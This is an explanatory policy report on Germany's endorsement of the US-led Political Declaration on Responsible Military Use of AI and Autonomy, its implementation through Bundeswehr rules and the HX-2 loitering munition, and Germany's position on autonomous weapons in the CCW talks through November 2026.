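# Germany's Endorsement of the US Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI

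## What is the Declaration, and when did Germany endorse it?

Germany had endorsed the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (the Declaration) by 1 November 2023. On that day Kamala Harris, then US Vice President, announced in London that 31 governments had joined the United States in supporting it. The White House fact sheet for her visit, *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), lists Germany among them.

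The Declaration is a two-page text, drafted by the United States, on how armed forces should develop, deploy and use artificial intelligence. Unlike a treaty, it does not legally bind the states that endorse it. An endorsement is a public statement of support, and a government that later ignores it risks, at most, damage to its reputation. Germany's legal duties in war come chiefly from international humanitarian law (IHL), which requires forces to distinguish fighters from civilians, refrain from attacks whose civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military gain, and take precautions before they strike. Endorsing the Declaration did not change those duties.

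Diplomats had been arguing about one part of military AI, autonomous weapons, for years before the Declaration appeared. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty with 128 parties that restricts or bans arms with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. Its parties decide by consensus, so a single objector can block a decision. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which meets in Geneva to discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), weapons that select and attack targets without further human action once activated. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) recounts that by the end of 2025 the group agreed that international humanitarian law (IHL) applies to such weapons and that humans stay responsible for their use. The group still had no agreed definition of LAWS, and its members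 were divided over whether new rules were needed.

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023, and others followed in Seoul (2024) and A Coruña (2026). The summits cover all kinds of military AI, and their closing texts, like the Declaration, are not binding.

### From The Hague to the November lists

The State Department unveiled the Declaration, a list of twelve practices, at the first REAIM summit on 16 February 2023. According to *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (Depp, 2024), the draft essentially restated principles from existing US policy documents, and its main failing was that no other country had publicly signed on. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note for the American Society of International Law, found that there were still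 no announced endorsers in October. It also reports that an official of Stop Killer Robots, the main coalition against autonomous weapons, called the Declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and an attempt to undermine work on binding rules.

Meanwhile American officials were negotiating the wording with possible partners. According to Depp, most of the changes came from haggling over individual words. The twelve practices became ten measures, lettered A to J. Harris announced the first endorsers on 1 November, but Bruun and colleagues date the revised text to 9 November. The governments had presumably agreed on the wording among themselves before the announcement.

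The U.S. State Department published a second, longer list on 13 November in *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), a press release with the same title as the declaration itself. The list has 45 countries besides the United States, including Germany, which was already on the first list. The fourteen additions include the Netherlands and South Korea, the founders of REAIM, and Austria, the lead sponsor of the UN resolutions on LAWS.

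The published counts differ mostly because some include the United States and others leave it out. The White House list names 31 states besides the United States, which makes 32 endorsers in all. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a commentary by Steene and Jenks (2023), also gives 32. The headline of CNAS's *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails* counts the United States among the 31, so its total is one short. The 45 partners of 13 November make 46 with the United States. On 22 November a Pentagon news report, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023), gave 47 and attributed the number to the State Department's announcement of the week before. Either another state had joined by then or someone miscounted, but Vergun names no new endorser.

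Germany appears to have issued no statement of its own on the Declaration, and both lists that name Germany are American. The German Federal Government's *Jahresabrüstungsbericht 2023* (2024), its annual disarmament report to parliament, has sections on military uses of emerging technologies and on LAWS, but neither mentions the Declaration. They do cover the Geneva talks, the government's proposal to outlaw some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, and its co-sponsorship of a UN resolution on LAWS. This doesn't show that Germany took the Declaration lightly, but Germany's reasons for joining have to be inferred.

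### Measures A to J

Every measure is a "should". In plain words, the endorsing states believe that:

- A. Armed forces should adopt the Declaration's principles and put them into practice.
- B. States should take appropriate steps, such as legal reviews, so that their forces use AI in line with international law, and IHL above all. They should also consider how AI could help them to apply IHL and protect civilians.
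- C. Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of AI with high-consequence applications, weapons included.
- D. States should take proactive steps to minimise unintended bias.
- E. Relevant personnel should exercise appropriate care when they develop, deploy or use AI.
- F. Developers should work with methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation that the state's relevant defence personnel can understand and audit.
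- G. People who use AI, or approve its use, should have enough training to know a system's limits, to judge its use in context and to resist automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily.
- H. Each system should have explicit, well-defined uses, and its engineers should build it for them.
- I. States should test safety, security and effectiveness within those uses and over a system's whole life. If a system keeps learning, they should check that its critical safety features have not degraded.
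- J. States should have safeguards against failure, such as the ability to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

All ten measures apply to "military AI capabilities", a much broader term than "autonomous weapons". Steene and Jenks include weapons, software that helps commanders decide, systems that combine intelligence data, and programs for payroll, accounting, recruitment and promotion. Steene, a Pentagon adviser, worked on the text, but Jenks, a legal adviser in the US Army, had no part in it. Their commentary is good evidence of what the US government meant, though German officials are free to interpret the same words more strictly.

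The Declaration's wide scope partly explains its qualifiers, since a standard that covers both a payroll program and a missile can hardly prescribe one level of testing. Steene and Jenks therefore read "appropriate" as a sliding scale, with more rigorous tests under measure I and stronger safeguards under measure J when a failure would have worse consequences. This is sensible engineering practice, but it leaves each government to decide what is appropriate. Two endorsers could treat the same targeting software quite differently while both claiming to follow the text.

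In measure E, the word "relevant" limits the call for care to people whose work involves a given system. In measure F, it limits who may examine the system, and Steene and Jenks state explicitly that nobody outside a state's own defence establishment gains a right to audit anything. Neither a member of the Bundestag nor an allied government could rely on measure F to see the training data of a German targeting system.

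The measure on "unintended bias" is aimed at bias that nobody chose, for instance by race, sex or religion. The word "unintended" leaves out deliberate bias. Steene and Jenks give the example of a program that screens soldiers for promotion, which an army short of air-defence officers might deliberately set to favour them. The drafters wrote "minimize" because they thought unintended bias could not be eliminated completely.

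Measure C covers development and deployment but not use. For use, Steene and Jenks point to measures B, E and G, which provide for lawful conduct, care and training but not for supervision by a senior official.

### What changed between February and November

Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduces the twelve February practices, so they can be compared line by line with the November text. The November list omits two of them, one on nuclear weapons and one on further talks among the endorsers. The nuclear practice does not appear anywhere in the November text. The pledge to keep talking moved to the commitments at the end, though Depp describes it as abandoned.

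| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Human control over actions critical to decisions on their use | No mention |
| Legal compliance | "Effective steps" | "Appropriate steps", with a new sentence on protecting civilians |
| Principles for AI | States adopt, publish and implement them | States adopt and implement them |
| Care by personnel | Includes "appropriate levels of human judgment" | The phrase is gone |
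| Bias | "Deliberate steps" | "Proactive steps" |
| Design records | Auditable | Transparent to, and auditable by, relevant defence personnel |
| Automation bias | No mention | Part of the training measure |
| Switching a system off | An ability that states should build in | An example of a safeguard |
| Exports | A topic for further talks | No mention |

The February passage on nuclear weapons called for "human control and involvement" in every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use them. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* traces the wording to a paper that the United States, Britain and France submitted to a nuclear non-proliferation conference in August 2022, before the Declaration. According to Depp, the passage was removed because many prospective endorsers were reluctant to agree to limits on nuclear weapons,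 believing that such limits would lend the weapons legitimacy. He does not name the objectors, and no evidence links Germany to the deletion. Fortune (2024) reported that similar language appeared in the text of the Seoul REAIM summit in September 2024.

Depp considers the other changes either improvements or exceedingly minor, which is fair for some of them. Automation bias is a danger with software that recommends targets, and the February text did not address it. Changing "deliberate" to "proactive" replaced the Pentagon's term with the one in NATO's AI principles, which may have made the text easier for allies to accept.

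But he leaves out two losses. The February version called on states to design their systems so that operators could disengage or deactivate them. The November version gives that ability only as an example of a safeguard, so a state could follow measure J with a different safeguard and no off switch. The November version also dropped "appropriate levels of human judgment" from the measure on care, which left human judgment only in the training measure, as something that well-trained people exercise. The preamble still refers to "a responsible human chain of command and control", but none of the ten measures requires a human to control a weapon. Whether to require human control is the central question in the Geneva talks and in Germany's position there.

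### What the text leaves out, and who stayed away

The Declaration does not ban any weapon or any use of one. A state could endorse it and then field a weapon that picks its own targets, provided that it had reviewed, tested and overseen the weapon as the measures describe and used it lawfully. The Declaration provides for no inspections, no body to receive complaints and no penalties for governments that fall short. According to the American Society of International Law's note, this reflects the policy of the United States, which wanted guardrails that make military AI usable and the flexibility of a non-binding text, and held that existing law already regulates the technology adequately. Treaty campaigners reject the view that existing law is adequate.

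The Declaration's light text made it easy to join. In January 2024, Pentagon official Michael Horowitz said it had 51 endorsers, including the United States, according to DefenseScoop's *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new ‘responsible AI’ declaration* (2024). Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) counted 54 when the endorsers first met that March. By late October 2024 there were close to 60, with Ukraine, Israel, New Zealand, Panama and Ethiopia among the more recent to join, according to DefenseScoop's *Nearly 60 militaries now endorse U.S.-launched pledge on ‘responsible AI’* (2024).

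China and Russia were missing from the start, and Horowitz confirmed in January 2024 that neither took part. India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, had not joined by March 2024. Some US allies were also missing. Poland and Norway are not on the list of 13 November 2023, and Norway was still absent in March. Depp, who favours the Declaration, argued that an agreement among states that already agree only writes down an existing norm. To change anyone's conduct, he argued, the United States would have to bring in governments that would not otherwise follow that norm.

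## What did Germany undertake, and what has it done?

After the ten measures, the Declaration lists six commitments. Here the verb is "will" instead of "should". In the text that Steene and Jenks reproduce, each endorsing state will:

- implement the measures when it develops, deploys or uses military AI;
- make its commitment public and release "appropriate information" about implementation;
- support other appropriate efforts to keep military AI responsible and lawful;
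- continue discussions with the other endorsers;
- promote effective implementation, and refine the measures or add new ones that the endorsers find appropriate;
- engage the rest of the international community, including in other forums, without prejudice to talks already under way there.

The proviso at the end suited Germany, which could endorse the Declaration without giving up its proposals in Geneva.

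Most of what Germany has disclosed about its part in the Declaration comes from a five-page paper on its views on military AI, which it submitted on 11 April 2025 for a report by the UN Secretary-General (Germany 2025). The government wrote that it had endorsed the Declaration, was "actively engaged" in its implementation process and was co-chairing the working group on oversight with Austria. Austria or the United States could easily contradict the claim about co-chairing if it were false, but "actively engaged" is too vague to check.

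### Publicity and support for other efforts

Germany made its commitment public in that submission, if not earlier. It has released much less about implementation. In the submission, Germany lists some uses of AI in the Bundeswehr, its armed forces, such as predictive maintenance, logistics and early detection of crises. It also affirms high legal and ethical standards, but reports no tests, legal reviews or training.

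BMVg's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the defence ministry's concept for AI across its whole area of responsibility, gives more detail. It has been in force since 9 April 2026, and the published version is based largely on the classified one. In August the Bundeswehr (2026) added a web page on its ethical standards, which states that people should continue to make the important decisions, with AI in support. Neither document addresses the Declaration measure by measure. Germany can say that it has kept its commitment, since this requires only "appropriate" information.

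Of the six commitments, support for other efforts is the best documented. In its submission, Germany lists the first two REAIM texts, the Paris declaration of February 2025 on human control, and its place in the core group behind UN resolution 79/239. It also belongs to the AI Partnership for Defence, in which like-minded states share practices and coordinate their messages on AI policy. It helps fund UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, and takes part in its expert network on military AI. In June 2024 it hosted a conference in Berlin on AI and weapons of mass destruction. Ermert (2026) reported from A Coruña in *Artificial Intelligence* that Germany also signed the latest REAIM text. Germany might well have done all this without the Declaration, but the commitment is only to support such work.

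Evidence that Germany has promoted the Declaration to other countries is weaker. In the submission, Germany told other UN members that it wanted to broaden support for the Declaration, which was a small act of promotion. The submission doesn't name any government that Germany approached or persuaded.

### The plenary and the working group on oversight

The endorsers began their discussions at a plenary near Washington on 19 and 20 March 2024. Akin Gump counted 161 participants from 60 countries. According to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024), 46 of the 54 endorsing governments came, along with 14 observers that had not endorsed the declaration. Germany probably attended, but neither account lists the delegations. The agenda drew heavily on the Pentagon's practice, including an online toolkit for officials who work with AI.

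The participants set up three working groups to work on the details of implementation for a year. The United States and Bahrain took "assurance", which covers defined uses, testing and safeguards (measures H, I and J). Canada and Portugal took "accountability", which covers care, auditable documentation and training (E, F and G). Austria took "oversight", which covers legal reviews, senior officials and unintended bias (B, C and D).

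Germany was not among the first chairs, and its submission doesn't give the date it became one. Breaking Defense reported that Austria would lead its group alone, "at least for now", so Germany must have joined Austria as a chair between late March 2024 and 11 April 2025.

"Oversight" in the group's name comes closest to measure C, on the role of senior officials. Steene and Jenks give the example of a Pentagon directive that, with some exceptions, requires an autonomous weapon to pass a senior-level review before formal development and another before it reaches the troops. The group does not inspect the endorsing states or focus on how soldiers supervise weapons in action. Germany's role therefore concerns how a defence ministry manages its AI programmes, and only indirectly how much control a person must keep over an attack.

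Neither chair appears to have published a report or guideline from the group, and there is no sign that the endorsers have refined any of the ten measures since November 2023. Germany's leading role is good evidence that it kept taking part in the talks, but does not show much about what they achieved.

The current state of the process is unclear. In March 2024 the endorsers planned a second conference for 2025, at a location not yet chosen. Neither Germany's submission nor the ministry's AI concept mentions that conference, or any meeting of the plenary or the working groups since January 2025. In April 2025 Germany described its co-chairing in the present tense, and a year later the AI concept still listed the Declaration among the initiatives to which Germany contributes. The governments meet in private, so the groups could have continued without any public record.

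### Rules inside the Bundeswehr

Germany's most important commitment is to implement the measures, which depends on domestic rules. The EU's AI Act does not provide these rules because it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The ministry tells its staff to check in every case whether the exemption applies, partly because the Act's documentation and transparency duties could slow the build-up of new capabilities. The government has not created separate legal rules for armed drones either. They are subject to the same international and constitutional law as other weapons, according to a government answer summarised in the Bundestag's *Vorgaben beim Einsatz bewaffneter unbemannter Systeme* (2026).

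That leaves internal rules, and these follow NATO. The alliance adopted six Principles of Responsible Use in 2021, with German help in the drafting. Under the AI concept, a system must pass a check against the law and the NATO principles before anyone may put it into service. The principles overlap heavily with the Declaration:

| NATO principle | Nearest measures | Example from the ministry's AI concept |
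|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | B | Legal review of new weapons |
| Responsibility and accountability | C, E | A named person or system component responsible for each decision |
| Explainability and traceability | F | Logs, version records and documentation for each system |
| Reliability | H, I | Validation by staff who were not directly involved in development |
| Governability | J | Monitoring of systems in operation |
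| Bias mitigation | D | Regular automated checks for bias |

Some of NATO's principles match the Declaration's measures only loosely. NATO's principle of responsibility calls for human accountability, whereas measure C calls for senior officials to be involved. The ministry's phrase "person or system component" is also odd, since nobody can hold a component to account, but elsewhere in the concept the ministry makes clear that people are accountable for the use of weapons with autonomous functions and for any violations of IHL. Training (measure G) has no NATO principle of its own, but the concept has a chapter on it.

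The ministry's guidelines on human control go further than the Declaration. *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a study by the Bundestag's research service, has a section on them. In the AI concept, the ministry lists conditions under which it considers people to be in control of a weapon with autonomous functions. They must have proper training, understand how the weapon works and be able to monitor its reliability. They must set its rules of use and fix the objective, types of target, duration and area of each mission. The weapon must also stay within a responsible chain of command.

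The ministry also distinguishes human control from human interaction. It says people take part in selecting and engaging targets "whenever possible", but not every use of a weapon requires this. Combat in the air or at sea, far from civilians, may require less interaction than combat in a city. When Eckert (2026), in *Autonome Waffen*, asked for examples, the ministry described a ship whose defences engage incoming missiles, drones or attack boats on their own once a person has released them. Its other example was suppressive fire on enemy positions to rescue isolated soldiers. It would not say which steps of an attack a human must always decide.

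According to Eckert, Germany now interprets human control more broadly than in 2020, when the government told parliament that a human must decide on, control and answer for the use of a weapon "as such", including its limits and conditions. The change may be smaller than it looks, because the older wording already concerned the use as a whole and did not require human involvement in every step, and the ministry still maintains that the decision to use force rests with people. However, the ministry now states openly that a weapon may select and engage targets without further human involvement.

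Little of this can count as a result of the endorsement. The duty to review new weapons comes from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The government's Data Ethics Commission, whose guidelines the Bundeswehr follows, reported in 2019, and the NATO principles date from 2021. The ministry's AI concept is more recent, but it bases the duty to ensure human control on the Paris declaration and takes its ethical principles mainly from NATO. A footnote lists the US-led Declaration among the initiatives to which Germany contributes. The concept may well carry out most of the ten measures, but the co-chairing is the only clear example of something Germany did because of the Declaration. So far, Germany fits Depp's point about agreements among the like-minded.

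### A test case: the HX-2

The Bundeswehr has begun to test the HX-2, a loitering munition made by the German company Helsing, in the field. A loitering munition is a drone that can wait in the air for a target and then destroys itself by flying into it. Wiegold (2026), in *Bundestags-Studie zu autonomen Waffen*, reported that the Bundeswehr had an HX-2 ready for launch on 22 November 2026, during an exercise by its armoured brigade in Lithuania. Software does much of the work of finding and assigning targets, while an operator monitors it and confirms or approves the steps. The HX-2 is therefore a good case for examining measures C, G, I and J.

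Under Measure C, senior officials should oversee the weapon's development and deployment. Steene and Jenks read this as more than general supervision of the armed forces, so an ordinary procurement decision would not be enough. The AI concept provides for a chief AI officer in the ministry, another in the Bundeswehr and a council to coordinate their work, but it leaves existing responsibilities unchanged. It appears to contain no counterpart to the Pentagon's two senior-level reviews. Germany does not appear to have published who reviewed the AI in the HX-2, or when.

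Under measure G, the operator and the commander who approves an attack need to know what the software can and cannot do. Automation bias is a particular danger because an operator who mainly confirms the software's proposals can slip into confirming all of them. The ministry requires users to be able to judge an AI system's results critically, and it wants commanders to learn when to permit, limit or stop its use. Each weapon project must also include a training plan. These rules are sensible, but no training plan for the HX-2 seems to be public, so outsiders cannot tell how long operators train or whether they practise rejecting bad proposals.

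Measure I calls for rigorous testing throughout the weapon's life. Under the AI concept, every AI system must be validated before use, and again after retraining or other changes. High-risk systems must also pass "zero-failure tests", which the ministry treats as a minimum requirement. The ministry requires dedicated test data for each system that the Bundeswehr "develops or develops further", but this may not cover the HX-2, which comes from a private company. The ministry also wants frequent updates to weapons, even during missions. Each update restarts the validation, so the need for speed will put pressure on the testing that measure I calls for. Germany has apparently published no test results for the HX-2, and it would have good military reasons to keep some of them secret.

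Measure J matters most when an enemy jams the connection. A loitering munition may then continue its final approach on its own, and the operator can no longer call it off. This does not in itself breach the measure, which gives deactivation only as an example of a safeguard. In passages Wiegold quotes, the Bundestag's research service sets out conditions experts have proposed for such cases. The weapon should pursue one target identified beforehand, not anything that fits a general profile. It should operate only within an extremely narrow area and time, and shut down or return at those limits. The ministry's own guidelines are looser on the first point, because under them people are to specify "types" of target, and a type can cover many objects.

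Frank Sauer of the Bundeswehr University in Munich, who has worked as an expert in the UN talks on conventional weapons, concludes from the study that loitering munitions pose no control problem if soldiers use them correctly. (Wiegold discloses that he and Sauer host a podcast together.) Sauer's conclusion is reasonable for a drone that loses contact after a person has confirmed a target and then flies only at that target, but it would not hold for one that went on to look for another. Germany does not appear to have published whether an HX-2 that lost contact would continue to the confirmed target, look for another, or crash.

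## What does Germany want in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons?

Germany wants the parties to the CCW to ban lethal weapons that operate entirely outside human control, and to regulate all other weapons with autonomous functions. The Declaration contains no bans. Germany has kept to this proposal since 2022, but it first suggested a political declaration as the legal form and by November 2026 favoured a treaty.

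### From a political declaration to a ban

When the GGE first met in November 2017, France and Germany proposed a political declaration on LAWS, followed by a code of conduct. The declaration would have states affirm that humans should continue to make the ultimate decisions about lethal force. Germany had suggested this non-binding text six years before it endorsed the American one.

In their November 2021 coalition agreement, the Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats rejected lethal autonomous weapons "completely removed from human control" and promised to promote the international *Ächtung* of such weapons. The word can mean a legal ban or only moral condemnation, and English translations of the agreement use both "outlawing" and "rejection". Küchenmeister, Brakel and Pletsch (2021), who were all campaigning for a legally binding ban, complained in *New German “Traffic Light Coalition”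 Ambivalent About Legally Binding Action* that the agreement avoided the term "legally binding", although politicians from two of the parties had promised such a ban during the election campaign.

Hoffberger-Pippan, Vohs and Köhler (2022) wrote in *Autonomous Weapons Systems* that Germany, unlike France, had no national position. They worked at the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP) on a project partly funded by the Foreign Office. They suggested that Germany had no position because the Foreign Office and the Defence Ministry disagreed, and because it preferred to reach agreement with partners such as the United States and France before acting. They wanted a position that would distinguish fully from partially autonomous weapons and give specific guidance on the role of people. Germany partly did this a month later, when it submitted a joint proposal with six other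 European states.

### The two-tier approach

That proposal, the *Working paper* (2022) by Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden, describes what diplomats call the two-tier approach. States would commit not to develop, produce, acquire, deploy or use fully autonomous lethal weapons "operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command". The seven governments reasoned that this ban would spell out existing law, which in their view already rules out any weapon that nobody can use in accordance with IHL, including any weapon outside all human control.

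Other lethal weapons with autonomous functions would remain legal, but only under certain conditions:

- When a state acquires or modifies a weapon, it reviews whether the weapon is lawful.
- During development, it tests how reliable and predictable the weapon is.
- Before a mission, people set the objective, the types of target, and limits in space and time that may vary with the situation.
- During the mission, people judge whether the attack respects distinction, proportionality and precaution. They approve any substantial change to the mission, and they can deactivate the weapon unless this is technically not feasible.
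- Afterwards, the state reviews what the weapon did where it can, investigates credible reports of violations and prosecutes suspects as appropriate.

Much of the seven governments' proposal resembles the Declaration's measures on legal review, training, testing and safeguards. But none of the Declaration's ten measures limits where or for how long a weapon may operate, or calls for an investigation after an attack. The seven governments also wanted human control throughout a weapon's life, while the Declaration relies on careful and well-trained personnel. But the Declaration covers all military AI, not only lethal weapons as their proposal does.

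The paper leaves the legal form open. It refers to a "normative and operational framework", which could be a treaty or a set of political commitments.

### The framework of human control

Germany's *Working Paper* (2024), submitted that November, called it paramount that states develop, deploy and use weapons only "within a framework of human control". Germany promised to work towards "an effective prohibition" of fully autonomous weapons and towards rules for the rest. In its April 2025 submission to the UN, it defined the framework as "technologically possible steps and actions" that set clear boundaries for a weapon's algorithm. IHL is a central part of those boundaries, and how they apply in practice depends on the context. Control in this sense includes human judgement as well as technical means.

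Under this definition, nobody needs to approve each shot. The defence ministry can say that even a ship's automatic missile defences are under human control, because people have decided in advance what the software may attack, where and for how long.

The phrase "technologically possible" is a weakness because a government could argue that it is required to keep less control where control is technically difficult, such as when an enemy jams the link to a drone. People most need the limits in those situations.

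Washington has also had a problem with the phrase "human control". According to Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues, American officials took it to mean hands-on intervention in the weapon and preferred "human judgment". The researchers advised Germany to adopt the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s formula, "human control and judgement". By 2024 Germany was relaxed about the wording and saw broad agreement on the substance, "whatever language countries choose".

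Germany's allies disagreed on substance as well as wording. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a paper on the "human element" from Germany and ten other European states, including France, Italy and the Netherlands. It also lists draft articles from the United States and ten partners, including Britain, Canada, Poland and the Baltic states, but not Germany. These articles based their prohibitions and other measures on existing IHL.

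### Is the banned class nearly empty?

Critics doubt that Germany's ban would cover any real weapon. According to Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues, Germany supported a French definition in 2021 under which a fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself and can also change its strategic mission. The 2022 wording adds that the weapon operates outside a responsible chain of command. Armies seem to have little reason to want a weapon with these features.

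Fersen (2026), in *Genfer Killerroboter-Konferenz*, objects that the German ban does not cover the much larger field in which a person still formally approves each attack while a machine proposes the targets, sorts them and sets the pace. He also describes two broader bans that the ICRC wants, one on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can reliably predict and another on autonomous weapons used against people. A drone that hunted soldiers within a marked area for an hour, on an officer's orders, would fall under the second ICRC ban but not the German one.

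The objection is right about the ban, but the conditions for other weapons are stricter than they first appear. The seven governments would commit to develop and use such weapons only when they meet the conditions, which would also rule out any weapon that failed them. One condition is that people must at all times have sufficient assurance that the weapon will act in a foreseeable manner, which comes close to the ICRC's ban on unpredictable weapons. The proposal therefore restricts weapons mainly through its conditions, but these have their own escape clauses, such as requiring only "appropriate" control and an off switch only where one is feasible.

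The word "lethal" narrows the proposal further. Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues pointed out that non-lethal weapons can also cause great suffering and are hard to distinguish from lethal ones. The disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, in its *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 2*, criticised states that insisted on lethality in order to narrow the talks. It does not name Germany there, but Germany's 2022 joint paper has the same restriction.

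### The move towards negotiations

From 2024 to 2026 the GGE worked under a mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, read out the full wording in Netherlands and You's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* and called it carefully crafted. The wording allowed supporters and opponents of a treaty to edit the same draft. In den Bosch's draft became known as the rolling text because he kept revising it. He divided it into "boxes", each on a different part of a possible instrument, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025).

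In September 2025 Germany joined 41 other states in calling this draft a "sufficient basis for negotiations of an instrument" (*Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS*, 2025). The statement does not explicitly call for a treaty, but it went further than anything in Germany's 2024 paper. *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, by the British campaign group Article 36, lists all the signatories. The group criticised the draft for not banning autonomous weapons aimed at people, but conceded that states were unlikely to agree on a ban soon.

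Four more states joined the statement in November 2025, bringing the total to 46, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?*. Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland's *Working paper* (2025) put the statement before the annual meeting of CCW parties and again listed Germany.

The 18 December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. This class is far broader than the one Germany would ban, because it includes weapons that work within limits set by people. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in March that the draft proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control" to keep such weapons lawful. This wording combined Germany's term with the one the United States preferred.

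The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4 to 5 September 2026. At a preparatory meeting the following week, In den Bosch said the report includes a characterisation of LAWS, prohibitions and regulations based on IHL, a requirement of control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk, and measures on responsibility, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. France told the same meeting that the report confirmed the two-tier approach.

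Human Rights Watch reported that Russia, the United States and others weakened widely supported provisions of the text during negotiations. The text lost its references to design, development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. According to *Maschine am Abzug* (Rohrbach 2026), negotiators also deleted the requirement that a person check targets generated by AI, and weakened or removed guidance on when a state must review a weapon again, for example after a software update. France's list of topics still missing included limits on how far a weapon may change its own mission.

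Germany and its partners had asked for several of these things in 2022, including tests of predictability and reliability, legal review of modified weapons, and human approval for major changes to a mission. Germany got the structure it wanted but lost much of the detail that would have made the conditions effective.

By then, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, 70 of them parties to the CCW. It did not name the states, but Germany was almost certainly among them, since it had signed the joint statement and still publicly supported a treaty in November.

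### Germany and the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly in New York decides by majority, so no single state can block a resolution there, but its resolutions are not binding. Germany co-sponsored the first one on LAWS in 2023. In its November 2024 paper, Germany congratulated Austria and the co-sponsors of that year's resolution on its "overwhelming support" and thanked them for underlining the GGE's central place. Germany hoped that a 2025 meeting in New York would complement the work in Geneva, not replace it, and called the CCW "uniquely suited" to the task.

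In the General Assembly, 163 states have supported a call for the Geneva talks to produce an agreement, according to a November 2026 *Tagesspiegel* report that Fersen cites. Russia, the United States, Belarus, North Korea and Israel opposed it. Germany was not among them, and its record suggests that it voted in favour, though it may have abstained.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties review the treaty every five years. At the conference that opened in Geneva on 16 November, they had to decide what would follow the GGE's report. In August, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC had appealed to governments to start formal negotiations there (Wiegold 2026, *UN und Rotes Kreuz dringen auf Regeln für autonome Waffensysteme*).

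Germany had been cautious at the preparatory meeting in September. Its ambassador praised the consensus on the report and looked forward to "moving on in this very important matter", according to the automatic transcript of the opening day, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026). The ambassador's general statement did not mention a treaty or a negotiating mandate, though Germany also aligned itself with a separate statement by the European Union. Austria, which co-chairs the Declaration's oversight group with Germany, said more bluntly that another mandate for mere discussion would solve nothing. It demanded negotiations on a protocol, an addition to the CCW that would bind the states that joined it.

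The two largest opponents, Russia and the United States, had already stated their positions. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, wanted the GGE to "remain a forum for discussions" and said each state should choose its own methods of human control. The United States, according to the United Nations transcript of the second day, wanted a mandate of several years with more sessions, in which experts would clarify how existing IHL applies. France said the mandate "could be" one for negotiations, but offered to work towards whatever all parties could accept.

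Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations before the conference, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports. Germany was not a sponsor. According to Rohrbach, the Peruvian chair of the responsible committee suggested that states draft a new protocol by 2028.

On the opening day, Russia blocked the formal talks by refusing to adopt the agenda. It wanted to restrict the right of the European Union and other observers to speak. The news agency dpa reported in *Regeln für Killerroboter* (Pforzheimer-Zeitung, 2026) that the United States, Israel, Belarus and Britain, like Russia, had reservations about binding rules, while almost 100 countries supported negotiating them. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that some were hiding behind Russia.

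The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November with a two-year mandate. Government experts are to "elaborate" a possible agreement by 2028 and discuss further elements. They are also to recommend whether it should later become a legally binding treaty, so the parties again postponed the main question. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement", though she conceded that the glass could look half empty.

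Before the conference, the German government had spoken in favour of a binding treaty based on the two-tier model. During the talks, according to dpa, its delegation made clear that it would accept less to avoid blocking consensus. Germany lost some leverage as a result, since opponents had less reason to compromise once a large supporter had shown that it would settle for less. But holding out would probably have gained nothing, because the consensus rule allowed Germany to block a weak mandate but not to force through a strong one, and without any mandate the talks would have stopped.

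### Does soft law delay a treaty?

Campaigners fear that non-binding texts such as the Declaration give governments an excuse to put off a treaty. Rohrbach argues that years of non-binding talks have not persuaded the United States, Russia, China or Israel to support a ban. Meanwhile, autonomous weapons are spreading, and Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) points to their deployment in Ukraine. A ban will be harder to agree if armed forces have already built their plans around these weapons.

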